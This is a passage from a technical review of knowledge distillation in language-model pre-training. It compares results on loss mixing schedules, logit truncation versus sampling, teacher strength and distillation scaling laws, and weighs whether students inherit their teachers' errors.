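Temperature made little difference between 0.05 and 2, where the average stayed between 38.3 and 38.7. The average was 37.7 at a temperature of 5, no better than the baseline, and 38.1 at 10. If flattening the teacher's distribution does harm, 10 should have been worse than 5, so the results are better evidence that high temperatures hurt than of how much they hurt. Peng and colleagues also tried four methods that adjust the temperature at each token. The best, which flattens confident predictions and sharpens uncertain ones, reached 38.8, against 38.7 for a fixed temperature of 0.5.

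The low end of this range matters for inherited errors because it exaggerates the teacher's preferences. At a temperature of 0.05, the confused teacher's probabilities of 0.50 for Sydney and 0.40 for Canberra become about 0.99 and 0.01, so the student's target is a confident mistake where the teacher was nearly undecided. The average test score was nevertheless the same as at a temperature of 1.

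### Schedules

The largest gains came from changing α during training. Peng and colleagues used a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which raises a quantity from zero over the first 10% of training, holds it at its maximum, and lowers it during the last 1%. They applied it to α, to the learning rate, or to both. The alternative for the learning rate was the more common cosine schedule, which declines gradually after a short warmup. The last column below leaves out the two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval:

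| Distillation share | Learning rate | Average of eight tests | Average without the two exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cosine | 37.7 | 41.3 |
| None | Warmup-stable-decay | 38.2 | 41.7 |
| α = 1 throughout | Cosine | 38.3 | 42.0 |
| α = 1 throughout | Warmup-stable-decay | 39.6 | 43.4 |
| α on warmup-stable-decay | Cosine | 38.6 | 42.3 |
| α on warmup-stable-decay | Warmup-stable-decay | 40.7 | 43.4 |

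The paper reports the best result, 40.7, as an 8.0% gain over the original baseline. Part of that gain comes from the learning-rate schedule, which helps even without a teacher. The fair comparison is with ordinary training under the same schedule, which scores 38.2. Distillation improves on that by 2.5 points, well above the noise.

The benefit of varying α is less certain. The schedule's whole advantage over a constant α = 1 comes from MMLU and C-Eval. On the other six tests, both students average 43.4. Guessing gives 25 on MMLU and C-Eval, and the two students scored in the high twenties and low thirties, a range where scores vary erratically in this study. In another part of the study, a student trained on up to 50 stored logits per token scored 33.2 on MMLU, while students trained on up to 20 and up to 100 scored 26.3 and 27.8, and nothing about the number 50 explains the difference.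 Small models may rise above the guessing level fairly suddenly once they can handle the multiple-choice format, and chance could decide which runs reach that point.

The order of the two losses seems to matter. Lowering α steadily from 1 to 0 gave an average of 39.2, and raising it from 0 to 1 gave 38.1. Using distillation only near the beginning and end, with the text loss in the long middle stretch, also gave 38.1, about the same as training with no teacher. Peng and colleagues suggest that distillation is most useful while the learning rate is high. This agrees with Rawat and colleagues' experiment, in which a weak teacher helped only early in training.

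The two studies differ in how much time they leave for the teacher's errors to fade. Rawat and colleagues' student trained without its teacher for more than four fifths of its steps. Under the best schedule here, α fell only during the last 1% of pre-training, about a billion tokens, while the learning rate was also falling. The instruction stage that followed was longer, but its learning rate started at less than a tenth of the pre-training maximum.

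### Larger students and more text

Peng and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with five sizes of student and two teachers, of 9 and 32 billion parameters:

| Student parameters | No teacher | 9B teacher | 32B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330 million | 32.6 | 32.1 | 31.6 |
| 670 million | 33.6 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| 1.9 billion | 37.7 | 38.3 | 37.9 |
| 3.8 billion | 42.0 | 44.9 | 42.9 |
| 6.8 billion | 44.9 | 48.0 | 47.4 |

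The two largest students gained about 3 points from the 9B teacher, far more than chance would explain. The smallest lost points with both teachers. Four of the five students did worse with the larger teacher, which the researchers attribute to the gap in capacity between teacher and student. They estimate that a student needs at least about a tenth of its teacher's parameters to benefit.

The most convincing results come from longer runs. After 500 billion tokens with the 9B teacher, the 1.9-billion-parameter student scored 45.4 and its baseline 44.2, while the 3.8-billion-parameter student scored 53.7 and its baseline 50.2. By then the larger student was well above guessing on the exams. Distillation raised its MMLU score from 46.9 to 52.4 and its GSM8k score from 29.3 to 36.2. Its lead over the baseline held at every checkpoint, growing from 1.3 points after 83 billion tokens to about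 3.5 near the end.

After about 250 billion tokens, the distilled 3.8-billion-parameter student had passed its baseline's final score. Distillation saved less than half the compute, however, because the developer also has to run the teacher. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token and running a finished model takes about two, so each distilled token here takes roughly 1.8 times as much compute as an ordinary one. Most of the saving disappears unless the developer reuses the teacher's logits for other students.

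Finally, the researchers combined settings that had done well separately: KL divergence, a temperature of 2, at most 50 logits per token, and warmup-stable-decay for both α (with a maximum of 0.9) and the learning rate. Students of 1.9, 3.8 and 6.8 billion parameters scored 41.2, 45.7 and 49.8, compared with 38.3, 44.9 and 48.0 under the basic recipe, so the tuning helped the smallest most. A better recipe may well exist, because the researchers lacked the resources to test combinations of settings systematically.

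### Logits from a half-trained teacher

All of these runs used offline logits. To test online logits, Peng and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter teacher from scratch on 400 billion tokens and saved its logits during training. These took up 180 terabytes, or 450 bytes per token, three times as much as GLM-4-9B's logits, because a partly trained teacher spreads its probability over more candidate tokens.

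A 1.9-billion-parameter student distilled on the teacher's first 100 billion tokens averaged 29.8, 20.9% below the baseline. On HellaSwag it scored 30.1, compared with 53.3 for the baseline and 25 for guessing. This student had copied a teacher that began with random weights, and the later instruction stage didn't repair the damage. This is the study's clearest case of a teacher's faults carrying over to the student, but the fault is general incompetence, so the result is weak evidence about specific errors.

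Logits from the teacher's last 100 billion tokens scored much better, at 36.3, but this was still 3.9% below the baseline. The researchers then lowered α to 0.1 and kept at most 50 logits per token, which gave 37.9, or 0.5% above the baseline. They conclude that online logits can work, but the evidence is weak because the student gets nine tenths of its signal from the text and the gain is probably within the noise.

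### Storing the teacher's probabilities

Storing full logits for 100 billion positions would take 58.6 petabytes. GLM-4-9B has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so at 4 bytes per logit each position needs about 600,000 bytes. Peng and colleagues kept only the most likely tokens until their probabilities added up to 0.95 (top-p truncation), then limited those to 100 tokens (top-k truncation). This reduced storage to about 15 terabytes, or 150 bytes per position. If each entry takes 8 bytes, 4 for the token's ID and 4 for its logit, that is about 19 entries per position on average.

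Truncating much harder made no clear difference. With p from 0.5 to 0.95, the average stayed between 38.2 and 38.5. With k from 1 to 100, it ranged from 38.1 to 38.7, apart from an outlier of 39.6 at k = 50. Even k = 1, which replaces the next token in the text with the teacher's most likely token, gave 38.4. Peng and colleagues suggest that the teacher filters noise out of the corpus in this case. But k = 1 would also replace a correct token with a wrong one, such as Canberra with Sydney, whenever the teacher ranks the wrong one first.

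Truncation could still do harm that these tests didn't detect. The researchers tested each model by taking its most likely answer, which depends on how it ranks the options. Truncation keeps the ranking of the top tokens but distorts their probabilities.

Suppose a teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and gives each of twenty others 0.01. Keeping only the top three leaves a total of 0.8. Dividing each by 0.8 makes the target add up to 1, with probabilities of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125 for those three and zero for the other twenty. The student then learns to treat those twenty tokens as impossible, even though one of them comes next a fifth of the time if the teacher was right.

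Skipping the division doesn't help. Anshumann and colleagues proved that if S is the total probability of the tokens kept, the gradient for a token's logit becomes

∂L/∂z_k = S·p_k − t_k

where t_k is zero for every token outside the top group. A student that already matches the teacher exactly, with 0.5 for the first token, gets a gradient of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.1, which raises that token further. The gradient reaches zero only at p_k = t_k / S, the same inflated numbers as before. This error is systematic, so more training data won't average it away. In the Canberra example, keeping only the top two tokens raises Sydney from 0.50 to 0.56. Truncation can therefore make a student more confident in a mistake than its teacher was. Whether it also removes hidden traits is a separate question, which experiments with planted preferences address.

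### Sampling instead of truncating

Anshumann and colleagues, at Samsung Research, avoid the bias by drawing tokens at random from the teacher's distribution. They draw 50 times at each position, and a token's target is its share of the draws. In the example above, the top token is drawn 25 times on average, the next two 10 and 5 times, and each of the twenty rare ones 0.5 times. About eight of the rare tokens are drawn at any one position, usually once each, which gives them a target of 0.02, and the rest get zero. Any single target is quite inaccurate, but over many positions each rare token's target averages 0.01, the same probability the teacher gave it.

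Fifty draws yield about 12 different tokens per position on the researchers' data. Storing each token takes 3 bytes (17 bits for its ID and 7 for its count), so a position needs about 36 bytes. For 100 billion tokens, that comes to 3.6 terabytes, a quarter of what Peng and colleagues stored.

To check how well the samples approximate the full distribution, the researchers compared the resulting gradients in a 300-million-parameter model. With 12 sampled tokens, the gradient was within 4 degrees of the gradient from full distillation. With the top 12 tokens the angle was 58 degrees, and with the top 300 it was still 30 degrees.

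They then trained 3-billion-parameter students from scratch on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, with Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, as the teacher. Calibration error measures the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right:

| Training target | Language-modelling loss | Calibration error | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 2.37 | 0.3% | 55.6 |
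| Top 12 tokens | 2.50 | 4.7% | 56.6 |
| Top 50 tokens | 2.40 | 1.8% | 57.1 |
| 12 sampled tokens | 2.35 | 0.2% | 57.5 |
| Full distribution | 2.34 | 0.2% | 57.5 |

Students trained on only the teacher's top tokens scored higher on the tests than students trained the ordinary way, even though they predicted text worse and were overconfident. This helps explain why Peng and colleagues found that truncation had so little effect on test scores. Anshumann and colleagues also suspect that truncation caused the drop in performance that Peng and colleagues saw in their smallest students. They saw no such drop in their own runs, which used students with 100 million to 3 billion parameters.

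Sampling worked about as well as full distillation, and sometimes seemed to work better. When a large model graded the students' written answers, the sampled student scored 65.6 and the fully distilled one 62.2. Since sampling only approximates the full distribution, this lead is more likely to be noise than a real benefit, although the researchers suggest that slightly perturbed targets may help. Longer training reduced some of distillation's advantage over ordinary pre-training. After 10 billion tokens, 300-million-parameter students had a language-modelling loss of 2.75 with distillation and 2.81 without it. After 100 billion, the loss was 2.48 in both cases, although the distilled students still scored 1.2 points higher on the tests.

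The same paper describes a simpler fix, giving the leftover probability to the token that comes next in the text. With the top 100 tokens stored, this recovered 97% of the improvement in loss from full distillation. It also counteracts the teacher's errors. If the developer stores only the top token in the Canberra example, Sydney keeps its 0.50 and "Canberra", the next token in the text, gets the other 0.50.

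The results depended partly on document order and on whether the teacher had been trained on the student's corpus. Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence. If they shuffle the documents differently for teacher and student, the teacher's probabilities reflect preceding text that is missing from the student's sequence. In one test with short sequences, this mismatch cut the benefit of stored logits to 79% of what a live teacher gave, while a matched order with longer sequences gave 96%. In another test, a 300-million-parameter student was trained on the educational text, and Llama 3 8B at first raised the student's test average only from 40.1 to 40.2. After the researchers trained the teacher on 50 billion tokens of the same text, the student reached 41.1.

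### Stored logits against a live teacher

Storing the teacher's logits saves time and memory and makes them reusable. In Anshumann and colleagues' setup, training on stored samples was 1.7 to 2.6 times as fast as training with a live teacher, and at most about 10% slower than ordinary pre-training.

In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) measured the saving on a single GPU. Their student was a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 3.2 billion parameters, trained on data from a fine-tuning collection, so this was not pre-training from scratch. Storing only the teacher's top 100 logits lowered peak memory from about 103 to 78 gigabytes and the time per step from 25.9 to 18.5 seconds. Computing the loss in chunks, without holding the student's logits for a whole sequence in memory, lowered the peak to 58 gigabytes. This allowed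 sequences of 32,768 tokens, four times as long as before.

Researchers at Multiverse Computing also report nearly identical training losses for stored and live logits. But these runs lasted only 15 steps at a very low learning rate, which is too little training to reveal a slow drift toward overconfidence. Their loss keeps the truncated probabilities without rescaling them, and its gradient has the same form as the one Anshumann and colleagues analysed. The same bias should therefore appear in a long run, though it may be small with 100 tokens kept.

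### Losses that treat tokens differently

Standard KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens. If the vocabulary is split into a small group of likely tokens and a group of all the others, the divergence is the sum of three terms. The first compares how much total probability the teacher and student give to the likely group. The second compares their distributions within that group, multiplied by the teacher's total probability for it. The third does the same for the remaining tokens, and its weight is only 0.2 in the example with twenty rare tokens.

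*ALRA* (Quang, Quang and colleagues, 2026) replaces both multipliers with 1, so the rare tokens count five times as much in this example and a hundred times as much where they hold 1% of the probability. It chooses the likely group separately at each position. It starts with the student's 25 most likely tokens, ensures that they include the teacher's most likely token, and keeps between 3 and 25 depending on how widely the teacher's probability is spread. It also adds a loss that compares tokens in pairs, with more weight on likely pairs that the student barely separates.

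The researchers trained students from random weights on about 1 billion tokens, with a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher, and compared the method with eight others. These are the averages over nine tests for some of them:

| Method | 200-million-parameter student | 500-million-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-training | 34.3 | 34.5 |
| Full KL plus text loss (α = 0.5) | 35.1 | 35.1 |
| Peng and colleagues' recipe, adapted | 35.6 | 35.9 |
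| Best other method at each size | 35.7 | 36.6 |
| ALRA | 36.6 | 37.4 |

The ranking is tentative. Guessing would average about 31 on these tests, and the larger ordinary student is hardly better than the smaller one, which suggests that 1 billion tokens is too few to train either. Quang and colleagues used one random seed and don't claim statistical significance. Their version of Peng and colleagues' recipe also leaves out the schedule for α. The comparison holds the number of tokens fixed, not the computing time, and ALRA took 23% longer per step than standard distillation for the larger student.

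Nobody has tested how such a loss affects inherited errors. Raising the weight of rare tokens should make the student copy the teacher's unlikely predictions more closely, including any that are wrong. In the paper's measurements on about 3.9 million tokens of text, the teacher's top prediction matched the actual next token only 53% of the time. Most of the mismatches are probably harmless, since many continuations are reasonable, but at each one the teacher could pull the student away from the text.

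Yuan and colleagues, at Baidu, continued pre-training an already pre-trained student, choosing between the ordinary and distillation losses by subject. Ordinary training did better on mathematics and difficult reasoning, while distillation did better on common sense and looking up facts. Using the ordinary loss for mathematics and code, and the distillation loss for everything else, worked better than either loss alone. Choosing the loss for each token, based on the teacher's entropy or the probability it gave the actual next token, didn't reliably help.

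These results don't fully agree with those of other studies. Peng and colleagues found that distillation improved mathematics in student models trained from scratch, and He and colleagues found that distillation in mid-training weakened factual recall. The stage of training and the choice of test probably both affect the results, so a developer can't assume that a result from one stage holds at another.

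### Using the teacher to choose the text

A teacher can also influence pre-training without supplying any targets. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MiniPLM*, use it to select the training text, and then train the student on that text with the ordinary language-modelling loss. They first train a small reference model on a sample of the corpus. For every passage x, they compute

log [ p_teacher(x) / p_reference(x) ]

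and keep the passages with the highest values. A standard cookie notice scores near zero because both models predict it easily. Garbled text may score below zero if the teacher finds it even less likely than the reference model does. A clear explanation of some chemistry scores high, because the larger model can follow it and the smaller one can't.

The method needs one number per passage. Splitting 50 billion tokens into passages of 1,024 tokens gives about 49 million passages, so at 4 bytes per number the total is about 200 megabytes. Gu and colleagues calculated that storing full probabilities would take 30 petabytes, which they judged impractical, although the later sampling method would need only about 2 terabytes. Selection also doesn't require the teacher and student to share a vocabulary. A Qwen teacher improved students built on the designs of Llama 3.1 and Mamba, which is not a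 transformer.

With a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher, the researchers trained students of three sizes from scratch and gave every method the same amount of computing during training:

| Student parameters | Ordinary pre-training | Distillation with a live teacher | MiniPLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 39.9 | 39.9 | 41.3 |
| 500 million | 43.2 | 43.6 | 44.8 |
| 1.2 billion | 44.9 | 45.4 | 46.6 |

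Distillation gained little or nothing because the live teacher used much of the compute budget. By the rule of thumb for estimating compute, the smallest distilled student could train on only about a quarter as much text as its baseline. The comparison doesn't count the compute MiniPLM uses to score the corpus in advance, on the grounds that the same scores can be used for many students. Stored logits can be reused in the same way, so the table compares MiniPLM fairly with distillation from a live teacher, but not with offline distillation.

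Selection should pass on fewer of the teacher's errors than matching probabilities, though the researchers didn't test this. The student isn't trained on the teacher's probabilities, so if a selected page says Canberra, the target is Canberra even if the teacher gives Sydney a higher probability. The teacher's mistake can still lower the page's score slightly, but one wrong prediction in a thousand tokens will rarely change whether the page is selected. Errors throughout a subject could matter more, because selection might then remove many of the pages that would have corrected them.

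## Controlled training runs: how strong the teacher should be

In Peng and colleagues' runs, most students did worse with a 32-billion-parameter teacher than with a 9-billion-parameter one. Both teachers were finished models, so the comparison couldn't separate the effect of a teacher's size from the effect of the amount of training it had received. Lu and Liu, at Princeton University, separated the two by training all the teachers themselves. They found that a teacher worse than its student can still raise the student's average scores. Their detailed tables show that students also picked up some of their teachers' weaknesses.

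### Twenty-four teachers

The teachers had 0.7, 1.7, 3.8 or 8.0 billion parameters and used the Llama 3 architecture. The researchers trained each size on 10, 30, 50, 80, 100 and 300 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. The main student had 1.7 billion parameters, started from random weights and trained on 50 billion tokens of the same corpus. The researchers tried six values of α (0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1) with every teacher, for a total of 144 student runs, and compared them all with a single baseline at α = 0.

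They measured three things. In-domain perplexity is the exponential of the language-modelling loss on unseen pages from FineWeb-Edu. The baseline's was 12.2, so it was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Out-of-domain perplexity is the same measure on 11 other collections, including news, court cases, code and text in several languages. Benchmark accuracy covers 15 multiple-choice tests. For each measure, the researchers took the percentage improvement over the baseline on every test, averaged the percentages, and reported the result at the best of the six α values. These are the gains in benchmark accuracy:

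| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8.0B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
| 30 billion | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| 50 billion | +0.7% | +1.5% | +3.4% | +3.2% |
| 80 billion | +0.9% | +1.8% | +3.6% | +3.9% |
| 100 billion | +0.7% | +1.9% | +3.3% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

The 0.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens was smaller than the student, had seen less text and had a much worse perplexity of 16.3, yet the student's accuracy rose by 1.3%. The 1.7B teacher trained on 50 billion tokens had the same design and amount of training as the student but a different random seed. It improved the student by 1.0% on in-domain perplexity, 3.5% on out-of-domain perplexity and 1.5% on the benchmarks. Among the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens that were at least as large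 as the student, the largest improved the student the least.

### Which gains are larger than chance

Comparing the twin teacher with the baseline also gives a rough idea of the noise, because both came from ordinary pre-training. On the same averaged measure, the teacher's benchmark accuracy was roughly 1% below the baseline's, so a gain of 1.3% or 1.5% is not much larger than the effect of a new seed. On several individual tests, the two models differed by more than 5%.

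Averaging percentage improvements makes this worse, because it gives a lot of weight to tests where the models score about as well as guessing. The baseline scored within 1.5 points of chance on five of the tests (MMLU, ANLI, CommonsenseQA, LogiQA and MedMCQA). On CommonsenseQA it scored 18.9, so an increase of 1.7 points counts as a 9% improvement. These five tests account for almost nine tenths of the average gain from the 0.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens. On the other ten tests, the average gain is about 0.2% with that teacher and about 0.1% with the twin teacher.

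Choosing the best of six α values can inflate small gains further. If each score varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1%, the best of six independent runs would look about 1.3% better than it should. The actual inflation is probably smaller, because the six runs share a seed and data order, and α itself affects the scores.

Lu and Liu address this by choosing a single α for each teacher, the one with the best average improvement across all 27 tests and text collections. The 1.3% and 1.5% gains don't change, because an α of 0.2 was already the best choice overall. The three largest teachers trained on 300 billion tokens give gains of 3.2%, 2.8% and 2.8%, compared with 4.3%, 3.5% and 2.8% before. So the results don't depend on picking a different α for each measure. But the researchers still chose α on the tests they reported, and 15 of the 27 are the benchmarks in question. To settle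 this, they would need to choose α on one set of tests and report another, or repeat the runs with new seeds.

The evidence from perplexity is much better. The twin teacher's student had lower perplexity than both its teacher and the baseline on all 12 text collections. Same-level distillation also improved in-domain and out-of-domain perplexity for students of 0.7, 3.8 and 8.0 billion parameters, with out-of-domain gains from 0.5% for the smallest to 7.1% for the largest. When the researchers trained teacher, student and baseline on 300 billion tokens each and tried only α = 0.2, the 1.7B student's perplexity still improved by 0.2% in domain and 2.8% out of domain. So an equal teacher probably helps, though its effect on benchmark accuracy is uncertain.

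### Why an equal teacher can help

Two networks with different seeds make partly different mistakes, and averaging their predictions cancels some of them. A student that learns from both the text and an equal teacher may get part of this benefit in one network. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) takes this explanation from theoretical work by Allen-Zhu and Li and applies it to a similar result with hard labels. A 300-million-parameter teacher, trained on 200 million tokens, generated new text without a prompt. A fresh student of the same size, trained on a mixture of the real and generated text, had a lower loss than its teacher. The best ordinary model of that size had a loss of 3.57. Averaging the predictions of eight such models lowered the loss to 3.32, and a single student trained partly on text from the eight reached 3.36.

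Averaging removes only the mistakes that the models don't share. If a corpus often names Sydney as Australia's capital, two models trained on it will probably both tend to give Sydney as the answer, and distilling one into the other won't correct the mistake.

### Weaker teachers need a lower α

The mixture formula implies that raising α does more damage with a weak teacher, because its probabilities are further from the text. With the weakest teacher (0.7B, trained on 10 billion tokens), in-domain perplexity was 2.9% worse than the baseline at α = 0.2 and 68.7% worse at α = 1. With the 8.0B teacher trained on 100 billion tokens, it was 4.2% better than the baseline at α = 0.8 and 3.8% better at α = 1. Across the 24 teachers, the best α for in-domain perplexity rose from 0.2 for weak teachers to 0.8 for strong ones.

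This helps reconcile the study with Rawat and colleagues' finding that using a weak teacher throughout training, at an α of 0.667, harmed the student. At α = 1, all of Lu and Liu's 0.7B teachers also lowered the student's accuracy. The two setups differ in other ways, including the flattening of the teacher's distribution, but a high α is a likely cause of the harm in both.

Weak teachers seem to help less as students get larger and train for longer. When teacher and student were each trained on 50 billion tokens, the 0.7B teacher made an 8.0B student 3.2% worse on in-domain perplexity and 0.3% worse on benchmarks, even at the best α, although out-of-domain perplexity improved by 1.4%. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's Gopher models, describes an early attempt to distil a small teacher into a larger student. Distillation sped up the start of training, but the gains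 over a full run were fairly small, and the teacher helped for a shorter time as students got larger.

A weak teacher might also be useful early in training, because simple targets may be easier to learn from. *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students of 135 million parameters, trained from scratch on 4.2 billion tokens. For the first half of training, the usual 1.7-billion-parameter teacher was replaced with a smaller model or with that teacher's own earliest published checkpoint. None of the three substitutes helped or did lasting harm. Every student's final loss was within 0.003 of the ordinary distilled student's, which is about the smallest difference the evaluation could detect.

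### When a stronger teacher does worse

Lu and Liu observe the capacity gap in two forms. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, benchmark gains shrink as the teacher grows from 1.7B to 8.0B. With the 8.0B teacher, gains peak at 4.3% after 30 billion tokens of teacher training and fall to 2.8% after 300 billion. Lu and Liu attribute this to a mismatch between teacher and student, and to large teachers' predictions becoming less useful to a small student after long training.

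The smallest teacher still gave the largest gain in two checks. With α fixed at 1, rather than chosen as the best of six runs, the 1.7B, 3.8B and 8.0B teachers gave gains of 3.6%, 2.1% and 1.2%. At the best α, leaving out the five tests near chance keeps the order but narrows the differences, to about 4.0%, 3.6% and 3.4%. The perplexity results give less support for an effect of size. In domain, the 1.7B teacher helped least, and out of domain the three gains were nearly equal, at 7.6%, 7.4% and 7.2%.

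A short training run may explain much of the reversal. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* compared a small and a large teacher and found that the small one was better in short runs and the large one in long runs. Google's team suspects that a worse teacher regularises the student, which matters less as the student sees more data. *Implicit Neural Representation Facilitates Unified Universal Vision Encoding* (2026) reports a similar crossover in an image model, where the larger teacher needed up to 40 passes through the data before it was worth using for classification.

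Lu and Liu's own longer runs support the same conclusion. When the student also trained on 300 billion tokens, at α = 0.2, the 1.7B teacher raised accuracy by only 1.0%, while the 3.8B and 8.0B teachers raised it by 3.4% and 3.1%. The 8.0B teacher was the best of the four out of domain. Lu and Liu emphasise that the 3.8B teacher still beat the 8.0B one on benchmarks, but the 0.3-point difference is well within the noise. On this evidence, a developer training a small model on trillions of tokens has little reason to prefer a weaker teacher for the sake of quality.

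### Why the gains are larger outside the training domain

Distillation improved perplexity by up to 8.9% on out-of-domain text and up to 4.3% on in-domain text. Lu and Liu conclude that distillation is better at passing on generalisable knowledge than at improving the fit to the training text. Ordinary pre-training already optimises that fit directly, so it is hard to beat there.

The results for individual collections suggest that distillation helps most with kinds of text that are rare in the student's training data. With the 1.7B teacher trained on 300 billion tokens, the average out-of-domain gain was 7.6%, but most of it came from two collections of code (12.2% and 16.3%) and one of questions in 11 languages (22.2%). The average on the other eight was 4.1%, not far above the in-domain gain of 3.3%. The student trained on educational web pages in English, which contain little code or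 foreign text, and the theory predicts that a teacher's less noisy probabilities help most where examples are scarce. Part of the gain may also be luck, since the twin teacher, without any distillation, was already 5.5% better than the baseline on one of the code collections and 3.2% better on the multilingual questions.

### What an average gain can hide

If a teacher worse than its student can still raise the average, a higher average doesn't show that the student left the teacher's mistakes behind. HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage, is a good place to look for inherited weaknesses. The baseline scored 51.1 on it and the twin teacher 51.2, so a new seed made little difference. All six 0.7B teachers scored lower, and so did all six of their students:

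| 0.7B teacher's training tokens | α | Teacher's score | Student's score | Student's drop as a share of the teacher's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 32.4 | 47.5 | 19% |
| 30 billion | 0.2 | 39.2 | 49.2 | 16% |
| 50 billion | 0.2 | 43.0 | 49.9 | 15% |
| 80 billion | 0.4 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 34% |
| 100 billion | 0.4 | 46.7 | 49.6 | 34% |
| 300 billion | 0.6 | 50.9 | 50.1 | Gap too small |

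Except in the last row, the student lost a share of the gap close to α, as the mixture formula suggests. The formula applies to probabilities and assumes an unlimited student, so such a close match on test scores is partly coincidence. Five of these six students improved on the benchmark average while getting worse at this task. They also all scored below the baseline on two science tests, ARC-Easy and SciQ, although the baseline's ARC-Easy score may have been high by chance, since the twin teacher scored 2.6 points lower.

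The 8.0B teacher trained on only 10 billion tokens is another example. It did poorly on the multilingual questions, with a perplexity of 26.6 against the baseline's 12.1. Its student improved by 1.6% on average out of domain, but the student's perplexity on those questions rose to 13.4.

Lu and Liu also compared about 500,000 individual tokens per model. On 2–4% of them, the baseline had the actual next token among its ten most likely candidates and the teacher didn't. The student's perplexity on these tokens was 55–65% worse than the baseline's, so it gave the right token only about three fifths as much probability. On another 2–5%, only the teacher had the token in its top ten, and the student's perplexity was 30–40% better than the baseline's. Both figures probably overstate the teacher's influence, because luck in the baseline's predictions helped decide which tokens fell into each group.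 An ordinary model trained with a new seed would also tend to do worse where the baseline had been lucky, so a fair test would include one.

These are all weaknesses in general skills. Of the 15 benchmarks, only TruthfulQA targets popular misconceptions. Its scores are too noisy here to show whether these carried over from teacher to student, because the twin teacher's score differed from the baseline's by 2.1 points, as much as most students' scores did.

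Rawat and colleagues' results by subject suggest that later training on plain text can repair such losses. On tests of world knowledge, their weak teacher scored 15.9 and the ordinary student 22.2. The student distilled throughout training scored 18.7, closer to the teacher's score than to the ordinary student's. The student switched to plain text early scored 22.7.

A strong teacher can also leave a student worse at in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. *Distilled Pretraining* reports this loss in distilled models, although they gain more from extra computation when answering. The loss was clearest for induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

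## Scaling laws: when distillation beats ordinary pre-training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many smaller training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Developers can use one to predict whether distillation will help in a much larger run. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, fitted a scaling law for pre-training distillation. They concluded that distillation is more efficient than ordinary pre-training if the student's run isn't too long and the teacher either already exists or will have other uses. If the teacher would be trained only to make one student, ordinary pre-training is a better use of compute.

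### Predicting an ordinary model's loss

The researchers began with a law for ordinary pre-training. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, it is

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^g

E is the loss that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The first term in the brackets measures the shortage of parameters and the second the shortage of text. Each doubling of N or D cuts its own term by about a quarter. Fitting the formula to 73 runs gave E = 1.220, A = 3355, B = 18,186, a = 0.408, b = 0.431 and g = 0.452. (N leaves out the parameters that represent the vocabulary.)

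For example, a model with 546 million parameters trained on 10.9 billion tokens sees 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of compute. The two terms are 0.91 and 0.86, and their sum raised to the power 0.452 is 1.29. Adding E gives a predicted loss of 2.51.

### Three families of runs

The distillation law is based on 697 further runs at Apple. The models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of C4, a corpus of English web text. Students learned by pure distillation (α = 1) at a temperature of 1, on a different part of the corpus from their teachers.

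If every model had trained on 20 tokens per parameter, size and data would always have risen together, and no analysis could have separated their effects. The researchers therefore combined three kinds of experiment:

- They took six fixed teachers and traded the student's size against its training tokens at several compute budgets. This isolates the effects of student size and student data.
- They took four fixed students and traded the teacher's size against its training tokens in the same way, which isolates the two sources of a teacher's strength.
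- They paired ten teachers with students of five sizes and gave each size at least four different amounts of text, to cover as wide a range of losses as possible.

At 20 tokens per parameter, every teacher in the second experiment improved the smallest student, which had 198 million parameters. Only teachers from the largest compute budget improved the 1.82-billion-parameter student.

### The formula for a distilled student

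Let L_T be the teacher's loss on text and L_o the loss that the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The distilled student's loss is

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁·L_o))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A′/N^a′ + B′/D^b′)^g′

The student's loss is the teacher's loss, L_T, plus a gap that is the product of three factors. The first, L_T^(−c₀), grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to match. The last resembles the ordinary scaling law and shrinks as the student gets more parameters or training text.

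The middle factor depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student could have reached alone. With the fitted coefficients, it is 0.11 when the two losses are equal, so the student matches such a teacher closely. The factor rises to 0.50 when the teacher's loss is 10% lower and to 0.83 when the teacher's loss is 20% lower.

The published coefficients are A′ = 2243, B′ = 24,181, a′ = 0.321, b′ = 0.637, g′ = 0.764, c₀ = 2.549, c₁ = 522.6, f₁ = 0.090 and d₁ = 1.315. Suppose the 546-million-parameter student has a teacher of 1.82 billion parameters, also trained on 20 tokens per parameter:

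1. The ordinary law gives the teacher a loss of 2.25.
2. The first factor is 2.25^(−2.549), or 0.126.
3. The teacher's loss is about 10% below the student's 2.51, and the middle factor is 0.52.
4. The last factor is 2.62.
5. The gap is 0.126 × 0.52 × 2.62 = 0.17, and the student's loss is 2.25 + 0.17 = 2.42.

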